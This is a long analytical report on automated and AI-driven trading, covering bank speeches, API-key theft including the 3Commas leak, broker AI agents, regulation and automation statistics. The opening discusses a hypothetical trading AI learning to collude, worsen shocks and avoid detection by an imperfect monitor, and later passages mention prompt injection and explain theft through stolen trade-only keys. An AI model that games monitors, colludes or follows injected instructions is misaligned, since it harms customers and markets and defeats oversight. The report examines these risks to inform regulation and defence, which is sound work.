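*Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024), a speech by an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, describes an imaginary trading program called Flo. Flo makes money by predicting what other traders will do, not by working out what assets are worth. Hall cited an earlier version of the simulations above as evidence that programs like Flo could learn to collude. He was more concerned that Flo might discover that it profits most when markets are unstable. It could then learn to make a shock worse, and nobody would notice this tendency on an ordinary day.

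Hall suggested training such programs to follow the regulators' rule book. He based the idea on a 2022 paper by Anthropic, in which a language model learns to check its answers against a written list of principles. Firms would have to adapt the rules to their own models and keep reinforcing them, because neural networks can forget earlier training when they learn something new. He said he was cautiously optimistic.

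He also wanted tests of whether a program values compliance itself "rather than just not getting caught". The difference matters if a firm tries to discourage manipulation with a simple penalty. Suppose a manipulative trade earns an extra $20, and a monitoring system catches 1% of such trades. A penalty of $1,000 costs the program only $10 per trade on average, so manipulation still pays. The penalty would have to exceed

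extra profit ÷ chance of detection = $20 ÷ 1% = $2,000

Even a penalty that large encourages the program to avoid detection as well as to stop manipulating. Training with an imperfect monitor can therefore make matters worse, and a firm would want separate checks that are not used in training.

In the meantime, Hall said, managers who deploy such a program are responsible for what it does and can't excuse themselves by saying that it behaved differently from a simplified explanation of it. He thought it was less dangerous to use neural networks to find trading signals and let conventional algorithms trade on them, which he understood to be current practice. The system would then have less opportunity to learn spoofing, because the part that places orders would follow fixed rules.

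In 2024 Hall was describing possible future systems rather than anything he had seen in the market. In October 2025 he told a parliamentary committee that the Bank then saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Officials have since sounded more worried. In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank, said that its frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that having a person oversee every action was unlikely to be realistic (FStech, *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*). That November, Hall warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Two weeks later, the Bank of England said in its *Financial Stability Report*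 (2026) that recent incidents had further illustrated how hard it is to control both single agents and groups of them.

Holding firms responsible for their programs should work fairly well against manipulation, because a regulator can point to particular orders from a particular firm. It works less well against tacit collusion, because each firm has only placed smaller orders than it might have, and no rule requires a firm to trade aggressively. Regulators could limit how much programs remember, which would make punishment harder to learn. But Dou and colleagues warn that such limits could strengthen the learning error, so the programs might keep colluding because of that error instead.

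Testing programs together looks more promising, and Hall proposed doing so in simulated markets with several agents. Drawing on the researchers' experiments, a regulator could force one firm's program to trade aggressively for a round and watch whether the others retaliate. But competing firms would have to submit their most valuable software to a shared test, and US futures traders fought hard against even letting their regulator inspect source code. The test would also miss collusion through the learning error, because then the other programs don't react.

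## From trading bots to brokerage agents: access to personal accounts

A regulator can ask a trading firm for its test records and the name of whoever approved its software. This kind of oversight works badly for people who run a trading program on a laptop at home, as some have for about two decades. MetaTrader 4, a currency-trading platform released in 2005, let customers install programs called Expert Advisors that traded their accounts for them. Crypto exchanges made the practice much more common because they are always open and let almost any customer connect software.

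### Keys to an account

A customer who wants a bot to trade for her normally creates an API key on the exchange's website and pastes it into the bot's settings, rather than giving the bot her password. One part of the key identifies her account, and the bot uses the other, secret part to sign each request. The exchange checks the signature and carries out the request if the key's permissions allow it. Anyone who has both parts can sign, so the exchange can't tell from the signature whether a request came from her bot or a thief.

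| Permission | What the software can do | What a thief could do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | See balances, positions and past orders | Find out which accounts are worth attacking |
| Trade | Place and cancel orders | Lose the money in trades, or pass it to an accomplice |
| Withdraw | Send money or crypto elsewhere | Take everything directly |

Most bots need only the first two permissions. The customer can also restrict a key further. With an IP whitelist, the exchange rejects requests from any internet address the customer hasn't listed. A withdrawal whitelist limits crypto withdrawals to addresses the customer has approved. Some exchanges let keys expire after a set period, so a forgotten key doesn't stay active indefinitely, and a customer can revoke a key at any time.

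The IP whitelist is probably the best of these safeguards against theft, since a stolen key won't work from the thief's own computer. It helps much less if the thief has broken into the bot company and can trade from its servers.

### Theft without a withdrawal

A thief can use a stolen key to take a customer's money even if the key doesn't permit withdrawals, though many customers assume otherwise. Suppose the thief owns 100,000 units of an obscure token, worth $10,000 at $0.10 each. The thief uses stolen keys to make other people's accounts buy the token, which pushes its price up to $1, and then sells them all 100,000 units for $100,000. When the price falls back to $0.10, those units are worth $10,000 and the victims have lost $90,000. The money left their accounts only through trades that they appeared to make.

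A withdrawal whitelist doesn't prevent this kind of theft, and revoking the key stops only future trades. Capping order size would help, as would restricting the key to a list of approved markets, because the theft requires a market thin enough for a few accounts to move the price.

### The 3Commas leak

3Commas sold bots that traded in customers' accounts on many crypto exchanges, so it held a very large number of keys to those accounts. In October 2022, customers of the exchange FTX found unauthorized trades in their accounts involving a little-known token, DMG. 3Commas and FTX investigated and blamed phishing, saying that customers had entered their keys on websites that imitated 3Commas. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, promised about $6 million in compensation, which he described as a one-off. FTX went bankrupt the next month.

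Customers of other exchanges then reported similar losses, including some who were sure they had never visited a fake site. 3Commas continued to deny a breach. In December its chief executive, Yuriy Sorokin, said that screenshots supposedly showing staff stealing keys were fake.

On 28 December an anonymous Twitter user published about 10,000 keys and claimed to have 100,000. Sorokin confirmed that the data was genuine and asked Binance and other exchanges to revoke every key connected to 3Commas. He said the company had found no evidence of an inside job. By then the crypto investigator ZachXBT had counted $14.8 million in losses among 44 victims, and press reports later put the total at about $22 million.

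Some 3Commas customers may well have fallen for phishing. But as long as the company insisted that phishing was the whole explanation, its other customers had little reason to revoke their keys, and the exchanges had little reason to do it for them. A single leak exposed the accounts of all these customers, although each had given 3Commas access to only one.

### Returns and frauds

There is little good evidence on what retail trading bots earn. The companies that sell them publish their best results, and customers who lose money tend to leave without reporting their losses.

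Success rates are especially misleading. A popular design, the grid bot, buys a little each time the price falls by a set amount and sells each purchase slightly higher. Suppose a bot buys one unit at every whole dollar from $99 down and sells each for $1 more than it paid. Every completed trade makes $1, so the bot's success rate on completed trades is 100%. But if the price drops steadily to $80, the bot owns 20 units that cost $89.50 on average and is down $190, which would take 190 more successful trades to recover.

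*All That Glitters Is Not Gold*, a 2016 paper by Thomas Wiecki and three colleagues, examined 888 strategies from Quantopian, a website where the public could write trading programs and test them on past data. It compared each strategy's historical test with its results over at least the next six months. Return relative to risk, the usual measure of success in the tests, explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Strategies that had been tested more often on past data tended to fall further short of their test results. A bot's past returns are therefore little help to a customer choosing one.

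Some bots have never traded. Mirror Trading International, a South African company, told customers that its bot traded currencies with the bitcoin they sent in. According to the CFTC, the company misappropriated at least 29,421 bitcoin, worth more than $1.7 billion. In 2023 a US court ordered its founder to pay over $3.4 billion in restitution and penalties, most of which victims are unlikely to receive. The CFTC later published a public warning titled *AI Won't Turn Trading Bots into Money Machines*.

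Simple arithmetic is enough to spot many of these schemes. A bot that made 10% a month would turn $1,000 into about $300,000 in five years, so its owner would have little need to recruit strangers.

### India's rules for retail algorithms

India has an unusually large number of small investors who trade options and futures. A 2024 study by its markets regulator, SEBI, found that 93% of individuals who traded equity derivatives lost money over three years. Algorithms produced more than 95% of the profits of the foreign investors and professional trading firms on the other side of the trades. This gave individuals a reason to want their own algorithms, and many vendors were offering them.

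SEBI set out a framework for them in February 2025. After delays, it applied to all brokers from April 2026. The framework has three main parts:

- **Registration.** Exchanges must approve the algorithms that brokers and vendors offer, and tag their orders with an identifier, so that an exchange can shut down one algorithm without touching the rest. If customers can't see an algorithm's logic, its provider must also register as a research analyst and write a report on it.
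- **Broker responsibility.** The vendor acts as the broker's agent, and the broker handles customers' complaints. A broker can no longer offer open access to its systems. It must give each customer a separate key that works only from a fixed internet address.
- **An order-rate threshold.** People who write their own programs need to register them only if they send more than 10 orders a second.

The rule on fixed addresses deals with the kind of theft that 3Commas customers suffered, and the rule on broker responsibility gives customers somebody to complain to. The threshold is less useful to them, because a customer can lose all her money with one order. Indian share trading lasts six and a quarter hours a day, so a program could send 225,000 orders in that time and stay unregistered. The limit protects the exchange's computers and other traders.

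Language-model agents don't fit the framework well. A vendor's agent would presumably count as an algorithm with hidden logic, and SEBI requires a new registration whenever such logic changes. But AI companies update their models every few months, sometimes without changing the name.

### Robinhood and its competitors

In 2026, US brokers invited customers to connect AI agents. The investing app Public began rolling out a service called Agents on 31 March, according to Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* Robinhood followed on 27 May with a tool for people who already had an agent such as Claude or ChatGPT. One of its vice presidents told Fortune (2026) that the company wanted "early adopters" to bring their own tools so that it could learn from them.

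The tool uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI agents to outside services. The connection works like an API key with permission to read all of the customer's accounts and trade in one of them. Robinhood (2026) suggested, for example, that an active trader could have an agent test a strategy on past prices and then run it.

At first, the agents could trade only shares. According to Finder, they can now also trade options and crypto, but they can't place multi-part options orders. They also can't transfer, stake or lend crypto, so Robinhood still separates trading from withdrawal.

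Coinbase, the largest US crypto exchange, launched Coinbase for Agents on 11 June, which lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and make payments. Coinbase compared the service to handing over a gift card rather than the whole account. In late June the online bank SoFi launched Composer, which has much less discretion because it carries out strategies that customers have set up as rules. The German broker Scalable Capital has also opened its platform to AI assistants, according to The News International's *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026).

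In September Robinhood announced agents that anyone could set up inside its app, with no outside software. A customer names the agent, opens a separate account and picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic. Roberts reported that all of Robinhood's customers would have access that week, but in its announcement, Robinhood (2026) described the agents as "coming soon to eligible U.S. customers." Loops, the standing instructions that can run overnight, were due after the agents themselves.

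The announcement also shows that the nearly 30 million daily transactions in Roberts's report were uses of Robinhood's tools, including price and balance lookups, which probably made up most of the total.

Finder counts about 200,000 agent accounts, compared with just over 150,000 in the announcement. It puts their total trading at over $1.6 billion, an average of about $8,000 per account. An account with $500 would reach $8,000 of trading by buying and selling its full value eight times. The sums still seem small, and many of these customers may just be experimenting.

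### Which limits are defaults

The services differ in how much protection customers get if they change nothing.

| Service | In place automatically | Up to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Robinhood, outside agent | Trades only in a separate account; an alert after each trade | How much to deposit; whether to require approval, where available |
| Robinhood, in-app agent | Trades only in a separate account; customer approves each trade | How much to deposit; a cap on trade size; whether to turn approval off |
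| Robinhood credit card for agents | A separate virtual card number | The spending limit; whether to approve each purchase |
| Coinbase for Agents | The agent must stay within the customer's limits | The limits on trade size and spending |
| Public's Agents | The customer must approve an agent before it starts | What to tell the agent to do |
| SoFi's Composer | Trades follow the customer's rules | The rules, and whether to test them first |

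Of these limits, approval has caused the most confusion. Roberts describes it as opt-in, but Robinhood says it is on by default for the in-app agents. Finder reports that Robinhood was still rolling out approvals for outside agents and that some customers didn't have them. Those customers can tell the agent to ask first, but they have to rely on it to follow the instruction.

The separate account is a stronger protection because Robinhood's systems enforce it. An agent that misunderstands or ignores its instructions still can't trade with the rest of the customer's savings. However, the account doesn't protect privacy. Once information read by an outside agent reaches the AI company, that company's terms apply to it.

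Approval also works less well the more an agent trades, even though agents that trade constantly most need checking. A customer can carefully consider two proposed trades a week. If an agent proposes 40 a day, she will probably turn approval off or start tapping "approve" without reading, much as Citigroup's trader clicked past 711 warnings.

### What US regulators have done

FINRA treated AI agents as a new area of risk in its 2026 annual oversight report, according to The Decoder's *Robinhood lets AI agents trade shares and make credit card purchases*. It warned that agents might act without human approval or go beyond what a user intended, that their multi-step reasoning could be hard to audit, and that general-purpose agents might not know enough about finance. In January a FINRA executive described how brokers were starting to use agents and asked firms for feedback, according to InvestmentNews'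 *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback* (2026). By July FINRA had not begun writing AI-specific rules, though it had told firms to expect more guidance and eventually rules, according to Duane Morris' *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance* (2026).

These warnings are sensible, but FINRA, which supervises brokers, addressed them mainly to brokers that use agents themselves. A broker would plainly have a problem if an employee let an agent trade clients' accounts unsupervised, and the law firm Debevoise warned registered firms about this in *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025). It is much less clear which of the broker's duties still apply when a customer connects the same agent to her own account.

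Seven Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), put this question to the SEC on 23 June. They sent 13 questions and asked for answers by 31 July. The questions included whether the SEC had approved any of these services in advance, whether a customer's choice of an outside agent relieves the broker of any obligations, and when an agent's developer would have to register as a broker or an adviser.

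Two of their questions concern failures that an account limit can't prevent. One is herding, in which agents trained on similar data all make the same trade. The other is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or message for an agent to follow. A successful attacker wouldn't need to steal a key, because the customer's own agent would place the bad trades with valid permission.

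The lawmakers urged the SEC to return to a 2023 proposal on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive software. The agency had withdrawn the proposal in June 2025.

The letter had received no public answer by 13 August, according to *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026). The post describes this as unsurprising because the letter was a request rather than a subpoena, its signers were in the minority party, and agencies often answer such letters late or privately. In October the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI, according to *The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). That suggests firms will have to work with the existing rules for some time.

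The closest thing to an official position came in May, when SEC Chairman Atkins said that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" (*Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*). He also said the SEC would not dictate which models firms use.

### Who pays for a bad trade

Robinhood holds customers responsible for losses from an agent's trades. On its help page for outside agents, it tells customers that "all investment decisions are yours", even if the agent places a trade without asking. Roberts reports that the company doesn't consider hosting agents to be financial advice, and that it compares following an agent's suggestion to acting on something a customer heard from a friend or read on the internet.

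This argument has some merit, since the customer picks the model, writes the instructions and decides how much money to risk. Brokers have hosted customers' trading programs for years without becoming responsible for every bad strategy.

The comparison with a friend is weak because a friend doesn't usually see an investor's whole portfolio, can't place orders in her account and doesn't charge. US law defines an investment adviser partly by whether it receives compensation for advice. Brokers are exempt if their advice is incidental to their brokerage business and they make no special charge for it. Robinhood plans to bill customers for the models they use, at the standard rate for the amount of text processed. It could argue that this fee pays for computing rather than advice, and no court has yet decided the question.

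LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026) also points out that even if an agent does give investment advice in the legal sense, it is unclear whether the adviser is the company that developed it, the platform that deployed it or the firm that licensed it to users. The SEC may decide this case by case through enforcement, followed by years of litigation.

Atkins's principle doesn't settle the matter when an outside agent is involved, as elmerdata.ai points out. The broker provides the account, another company provides the model and the customer connects the two, so any of the three could be said to have deployed the tool. That made Robinhood's position fairly strong in May. Its position is weaker for the agents in its own app, where it chooses which models to offer, supplies the market data and is paying for one of the models until the end of the year. Yet Robinhood's page advertising those agents,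 *Put institutional power to work*, still carries the disclaimer that the company does not "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" them.

Some disputes should be easy to resolve, whoever is liable. If a customer asks for $100 of a stock and the agent buys $1,000, the error will appear in the records, and Robinhood says its support team can compare her request with what the agent did. Disputes over vague instructions are harder to resolve. If she tells an agent to reduce her risk when the market becomes volatile, it might sell all $10,000 of her shares after a 3% drop. If the market then recovers the next day, she misses a gain of about $300. The agent arguably did what she asked, although a human adviser might have sold a fifth of the shares or phoned her first. A human adviser would also have owed her a duty of care, whereas under Robinhood's terms she bears the loss herself.

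## How much trading and investment is automated in 2026

Computers are commonly said to do 60% to 73% of US stock trading, but it is hard to find out who measured this. Cocksedge's *Beyond the Data*, an article in the trade magazine The TRADE, attributes the figure to JP Morgan and Bloomberg estimates in a 2022 survey by the Bank for International Settlements. That survey covers foreign exchange and privately negotiated derivatives, which makes it an unlikely source for a figure about shares. Dom Alberto's *algorithmic and high frequency trading*, a page on a Brazilian college's website, attributes the same range to FINRA. The page also describes Gary Gensler as SEC chair alongside a report from April 2026, but Paul Atkins already held that job in September 2025, when he made a statement that Better Markets' *CAT Fact Sheet* (2025) cites.

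The range could still be roughly right, but without a method to support it, nobody can tell whether it counts only trades by high-frequency firms or also those of a pension fund whose broker sells its shares on a VWAP schedule.

Other figures are well sourced but out of date. WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results* gives HFT's current share of European trading as 24% to 43%. ESMA published the same range in 2014, based on a sample of 100 stocks in nine countries in May 2013, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014).

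### What counts as high-frequency trading

ESMA's 2014 study is still worth reading for how much the answer depended on the method. It had data on about 10.5 million trades and 456 million messages, and it measured HFT in two ways. The first counted firms whose main business was HFT, which left out the fast trading desks of investment banks. The second looked at how each firm behaved in each stock, so a bank could count as a high-frequency trader in one company's shares but not in another's. WatersTechnology's *HFT May Account for Three Quarters of European Equity Orders* gives the results:

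| HFT's share of | By type of firm | By behaviour in each stock |
|---|---|---|
| Value traded | 24% | 43% |
| Number of trades | 30% | 49% |
| Number of orders | 58% | 76% |

All six numbers describe the same stocks in the same month. The shares of orders are the highest because high-frequency firms revise or cancel most of their orders, and there were about 43 messages for every trade. A writer could easily misreport 76% of orders as 76% of trading. According to Markets Media's *ESMA Struggles to Define HFT*, ESMA treated the two methods as a lower and an upper estimate and said that no approach could capture HFT exactly.

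EU law sets three conditions for a trading technique to count as high-frequency, according to ESMA's *MiFID II/MiFIR review report on Algorithmic Trading* (2020). The firm must use infrastructure that cuts delays, such as colocation, which means keeping its computers next to the exchange's. Its software must handle individual orders without human involvement. The firm must also send an average of at least two messages a second in one instrument, or four a second across all instruments on a venue, counting only instruments with a liquid market.

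Two messages a second comes to 61,200 over an eight-and-a-half-hour day. A program that sends one message a second in each of three stocks falls short of both thresholds, so it counts only as algorithmic. If its owner adds a fourth stock at the same rate, it can qualify as high-frequency.

ESMA collected figures from 52 trading venues in 24 countries for 2018 and 2019. HFT made up around 60% of share trading, well above the 2013 range. Some of the difference may be growth, but the definition of HFT and the sample both changed between the two studies, so comparing them can't show how much.

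The 60% also leaves out trading away from these venues. ESMA (2026) reports that trading on order books made up about 75% to 80% of European share volume between 2022 and 2025. If HFT still accounted for 60% of that and none of the rest, its share of the whole market would be 45% to 48%. The real share is probably somewhat higher, since HFT firms also trade outside the order books.

### Futures

The CFTC's economists used a much simpler test. They counted an order as automated if it came from an automated system, regardless of the system's speed or owner. An order that a farmer's broker works through an execution algorithm therefore counts as automated, just as a high-frequency market maker's order does.

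*Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) applied this test to all futures volume at CME from November 2016 to October 2018. Automated orders made up 84% of volume in currency futures, 74% in equity futures, 71% in interest-rate futures, 68% in metals, 67% in energy and 56% in agriculture. The volume-weighted average was about 70%.

This figure counts the two sides of each trade separately, which makes it easy to misread. If buyers and sellers met at random, software would be on both sides of 49% of the volume, on one side of another 42%, and absent from 9%. The same data could therefore support a claim that computers do about half of futures trading (counting only volume with software on both sides), 70% (counting each side separately), or 91% (counting volume with software on at least one side).

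The averages also combine types of trade that are automated to different degrees, even within a single contract. In the E-mini, software handled 77% of ordinary trades but only 32% of spread trades, in which a trader trades two or more contracts at once. Investors use spreads to move from an expiring contract to the next one, so the automated share dips whenever contracts expire.

A separate study by the CFTC's market oversight division covered eight groups of CME futures and found that only livestock was less than 70% automated, according to Gizmodo's *The Vast Majority of All Futures Trading Is Now Automated*. Haynes and Roberts put metals, energy and grains below 70% too. The two studies may have covered different periods, or one may have counted trades and the other contracts. In that case, a person's single purchase of 500 contracts would count once in one study and 500 times in the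 other.

Automation had risen in every major group compared with the previous two years, so 70% is more likely to be too low for 2026 than too high. In Nasdaq 100 futures, however, people's share of the volume grew.

### India

The best recent figures come from India, where the National Stock Exchange (NSE) publishes its own count. *Market Pulse*, the exchange's monthly review, reports that algorithms accounted for 57% of the value of share trading from April to June 2026 (Patnaik, Singhvi and colleagues, 2026). The figure was 39% in the year to March 2015. Business Standard (2025) reported roughly 54% for February 2025.

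Algorithms accounted for 70% of trading in equity futures and 60% in equity options, with options trading measured by the premiums that buyers pay. The exchange also reports that algorithms had a 66% share of all equity derivatives by notional value, which is the value of the shares or index underlying each contract. An option on 1 million rupees of shares might cost 5,000 rupees, in which case the trade is 200 times larger by notional value than by premium.

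Colocated computers produced 43% of share turnover. This is only a rough measure of HFT. Firms pay for colocation mainly to be fast, but the exchange doesn't test how many messages they send. Small investors contribute little to any of these numbers. Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump* puts retail use of algorithms in single digits and attributes the growth to proprietary desks, colocated high-frequency firms and global trading firms. It also gives a share of only about 40% for BSE, the rival exchange in Mumbai, so the 57% doesn't describe India as a whole.

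### US shares

US investors traded an average of 17.6 billion shares a day in 2025, worth $1.1 trillion, according to Cboe's *2025 U.S. Equities Year in Review* (2026). That is about 75 times the daily value of share trading on India's NSE. European share trading totaled €22.24 trillion in 2025, according to AFME's *Equity Primary Markets and Trading Report*, or about a month of US trading. A worldwide average for automated trading would therefore depend mostly on the US estimate, which rests on much weaker evidence than India's.

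The usable US figures describe groups of traders rather than algorithms. Markets Media's *How U.S. Liquidity Is Being Redefined* estimates that high-frequency firms and non-bank market makers accounted for close to 45% of volume in 2025. This trade-press estimate deserves less weight than an exchange's count. Small investors accounted for 21%, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence figure in SIFMA's *Monthly Equities and Options Market Metrics and Trends* (2026), but MEMX's *Retail Trading Insights* estimates 30% to 37%. Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *U.S. equity market trends 2025* reports that the 253 traders interviewed at North American investment firms sent nearly 40% of their orders through algorithms.

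These can be combined into a rough estimate. If small investors trade by hand and everyone else outside the high-frequency group behaves like the firms in the survey, then

algorithmic share = 45% + 40% × (100% − 45% − 21%) ≈ 59%

With MEMX's figures for small investors, the estimate is 52% to 55%. Hedge funds would raise it, since 63% of those in The TRADE's 2025 survey used algorithms for more than half of the value they traded. The inputs come from different sources and may overlap. Still, software probably decides how to trade more than half of US share volume. The top of the popular range, 73%, is harder to defend because it would require algorithms to handle more than 80% of the volume not traded by high-frequency firms or small investors.

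The estimate follows the European definition and counts an order placed through a broker's app as manual, even though computers handle nearly every step.

### Bonds, currencies and crypto

There is less evidence outside shares and futures. In ESMA's data, people did almost all bond trading on European venues until mid-2019, then the share done by algorithms slower than HFT jumped to around 80% in the third quarter. Markets seldom change that fast, and a few large venues may have changed how they classified their trades, so neither figure is a reliable guide to bond trading today. CME's 71% for interest-rate futures offers some evidence of how investors hedge government bonds, but little of how they trade the bonds themselves.

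In ESMA's derivatives data for the end of 2019, algorithmic firms entered most of the orders, but people still made about 70% of the trades. ESMA says this is probably because market makers quote constantly and most of their quotes never trade.

Eric Brown, a currency trader at the fund manager T. Rowe Price, told a conference in February 2026 that his firm executes around 10% to 20% of its currency volume by algorithm in a given month. That is far below the 84% for CME futures, but both figures can be right because fund managers do much of their currency trading directly with banks rather than on a futures exchange.

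A crypto exchange that counted the orders arriving through API keys would overstate how much of its trading is automated, because people also trade by hand in outside apps that use those keys.

### Money under management

Algorithms handled 57% of share trading on India's NSE, but funds that track the exchange's Nifty indices owned at most 2% of the market. These funds held $97.2 billion at the end of May 2026, and the companies listed on the exchange were worth about $5 trillion. Funds that track indices from other providers would add to that share.

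Index funds invest far more money by rule. BlackRock alone managed $15.3 trillion in June 2026, a large part of it in index funds. That total overstates the money run by rule because it includes funds whose managers pick investments themselves. The $20 trillion on Aladdin doesn't belong in this count because its users make their own decisions.

Harvey and colleagues' 26% share for quantitative hedge funds dates from the end of 2014. Betterment and Wealthfront together managed about $21 billion in 2017. Both figures are too old to use as estimates for 2026.

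Robinhood's figures for AI trading agents cover the number of accounts and the amount traded, but not balances. If the average account has traded its whole balance at least once, the agents control at most about $1.6 billion, the amount Finder says they have traded. That is about one ten-thousandth of what BlackRock manages. The limit would be higher if customers left deposits idle and lower if the agents traded often.

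### The figures together

| What the figure covers | Figure | Source and period | Powers the software holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic trading in shares, NSE | 57% of value | Patnaik and colleagues, April–June 2026 | Execution; at some firms, also the investment decision |
| Automated orders in CME futures | About 70% of volume | Haynes and Roberts, 2016–2018 | Execution; at some firms, also the investment decision |
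| HFT in European shares | About 60% of trading on venues | ESMA, 2018–2019 | Investment decision within limits, execution, first response in an emergency |
| HFT firms and non-bank market makers, US shares | Close to 45% of volume | Markets Media, 2025 | Mostly as for HFT in Europe |
| North American investment firms' share orders sent through algorithms | Nearly 40% of their orders | Crisil Coalition Greenwich, 2025 | Execution |
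| Funds tracking Nifty indices | $97.2 billion | Patnaik and colleagues, May 2026 | Investment decision, by index rules that people wrote |
| Systematic hedge funds | 26% of hedge fund assets | Harvey and colleagues, end of 2014 | Most of the investment decision and execution |
| Betterment and Wealthfront | About $21 billion | Company filings, 2017 | Investment decision from a menu, execution |
| Bridgewater's machine-learning fund | About $2 billion at launch | Bridgewater, 2024 | Most of the investment decision, by the firm's account |
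| AI agents at Robinhood | Over $1.6 billion traded | Finder, 2026 | Depends on the user's instruction |

The table has no rows for crypto, or for government bonds and currencies traded outside futures exchanges, because the evidence above is too indirect.

These rows can't be added together because the percentages have different denominators and the same dollar can appear in several rows. If a saver gives $10,000 to a robo-adviser that buys index funds, the robo-adviser and the fund company each report $10,000. When the index fund buys shares through an execution algorithm, the purchase also counts as algorithmic trading, and the seller may be a high-frequency market maker.

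Strong evidence shows that software places most orders in large markets. Direct counts of volume support this for Indian shares and American futures, and it holds for European shares even when only high-frequency trading is counted. It is very probably true of US shares too. Rules written by people also clearly govern very large sums, mainly through index funds.

Bridgewater's is the only row in which a learned model mainly chooses long-term holdings, and its $2 billion is tiny beside the sums in index funds. That figure covers only one fund, and firms such as Voleon would add to the total. But the total could be many times larger and still be a small share of the world's savings.

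Their share of trading volume may be much bigger, because high-frequency firms commonly use learned price forecasts to decide what to buy and sell. If such forecasts guided half of the HFT in European shares, they would influence about 30% of trading on those venues. The table does not show whether half is the right fraction.

UK firms already identify investment decision algorithms and execution algorithms separately in their trade reports, so the FCA could calculate how often software chose the investment and how often it placed the order. To calculate the share of investments chosen by learned models, the FCA would also need firms to state which of their algorithms are learned.

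## What this history predicts for general AI agents

A general AI agent can carry out many kinds of task for its user, and trading is only one of them. Five decades of delegated trading suggest six predictions about what happens as people trust such agents with money:

- Delegation starts with narrow tasks whose results people can measure quickly.
- Competition removes human approval of single actions.
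- Binding controls follow accidents.
- Limits work best outside the system they limit.
- Similar systems fail together.
- Legal responsibility stays with firms.

So far, agents inside financial firms have mostly followed this pattern. The exceptions come mainly from consumers who delegate to agents of their own.

### Narrow tasks and human approval

Firms are granting autonomy cautiously. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that in the October 2026 survey of UK financial firms, 22% of those that answered in full had agents with "conditional autonomy", a step below broad autonomy, which only 2% allowed. *An eye on AI in financial services*, by the law firm Burges Salmon, describes a global survey in which about 21% of firms had taken agents beyond the pilot stage. Burges Salmon thinks these are mostly fintech companies whose products have enough built-in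 rules for "higher autonomy in well-defined, repeatable tasks".

Consumers skipped the stage of delegating only narrow tasks to agents. Robinhood invites customers to have an agent build a whole portfolio, which is one of the hardest investment tasks to measure. The difference between consumers and banks probably has more to do with who bears the losses than with the technology. A bank loses its own money when its agent trades badly, while a broker can offer broad delegation and leave the losses with its customers.

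The evidence on human approval is mixed. Robinhood's customers can switch off approval, but JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs and Citadel still don't let AI decide trades, despite fierce competition. One reason may be that approval adds little delay for now. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports that TradingAgents, a popular academic design, takes over 240 seconds per decision. A 30-second human approval would add about an eighth to that time, but the same delay would make a high-frequency market maker's quotes useless. Approval will therefore probably disappear first where agents act often and fast, and last where decisions are rare and large.

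### Accidents and responsibility

This history suggests that regulators will set general duties for AI agents early and specific hard limits after somebody has lost money. Circuit breakers followed the 1987 crash, and the ban on stub quotes followed the Flash Crash. But the SEC adopted its market access rule, which imposed general duties, 21 months before Knight's failure, and Knight had certified that it complied.

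Agents fit this version well, because general duties already cover them and few officials want more rules yet. The FCA's *The Mills Review* warns that as people delegate more, risk will shift from harm within one firm towards system-wide harm, but it says nobody should "rush to write rules". Wang and Saxena cite a survey by the information company Wolters Kluwer in which 72% of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting the models' failures. However, Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts before any accident has occurred.

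Firms remain responsible for agents they use themselves. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, 2025) reports that Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said the regulator would apply its existing rules on senior managers and on customers' interests. The prediction that firms will be responsible looks much weaker for an agent that a customer connects to her own account. Robinhood's terms make the customer bear the losses, and the Bank of England regards liability and compensation for such transactions as unresolved.

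### Limits outside the model

Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs for trading agents built on language models, using a checklist they call FARSIGHT. None of the papers describes a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model to respond. Seven of the designs have published code, and none of the seven enforces a stop-loss or position limit outside the model. The published code for one of them, QuantAgent, lacks the risk-management agent and stop-loss that its paper describes.

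None of the seven releases can place an order, which makes their lack of limits less serious. They are research prototypes, and anyone who connected one to a brokerage account could add limits at the same time. But TradingAgents has over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and some of the people who copy it may not realise that it has no limits.

To estimate what the missing limits could cost, the researchers gave three commercial models a series of market snapshots and a holding of 300 shares. When the snapshot included an unsourced report that the company was under SEC investigation, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and a GPT model sold 77% of the time. When the models sold, they nearly always sold all their shares.

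The researchers also replayed real hoaxes, including a false tweet about Barack Obama from the Associated Press's hacked account in 2013. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases, and usually recognised the hoax when it didn't sell. When the researchers changed "Barack Obama" to "the President", it sold in 96%. It had apparently remembered the old hoax, which wouldn't help it detect a new one.

They then put agents that behaved like these models into a simulated market for a stock worth $100. Other traders buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price falls below $100, so roughly

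fall in price = shares sold per second ÷ 80

Somebody who sells 120,000 shares over ten minutes sells 200 a second, which should lower the price by $2.50. In the simulation, the price fell by 2.6%. A group of 400 agents with 300 shares each holds the same total, but each agent decides once every four minutes. If they all sell in response to one headline, they finish within four minutes, selling 500 shares a second, which should lower the price by $6.25. The simulated fall averaged 9.6%, probably because each sale moves the price further once the market becomes volatile.

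The table gives the average of the deepest falls, in percent, for agents that behave like DeepSeek.
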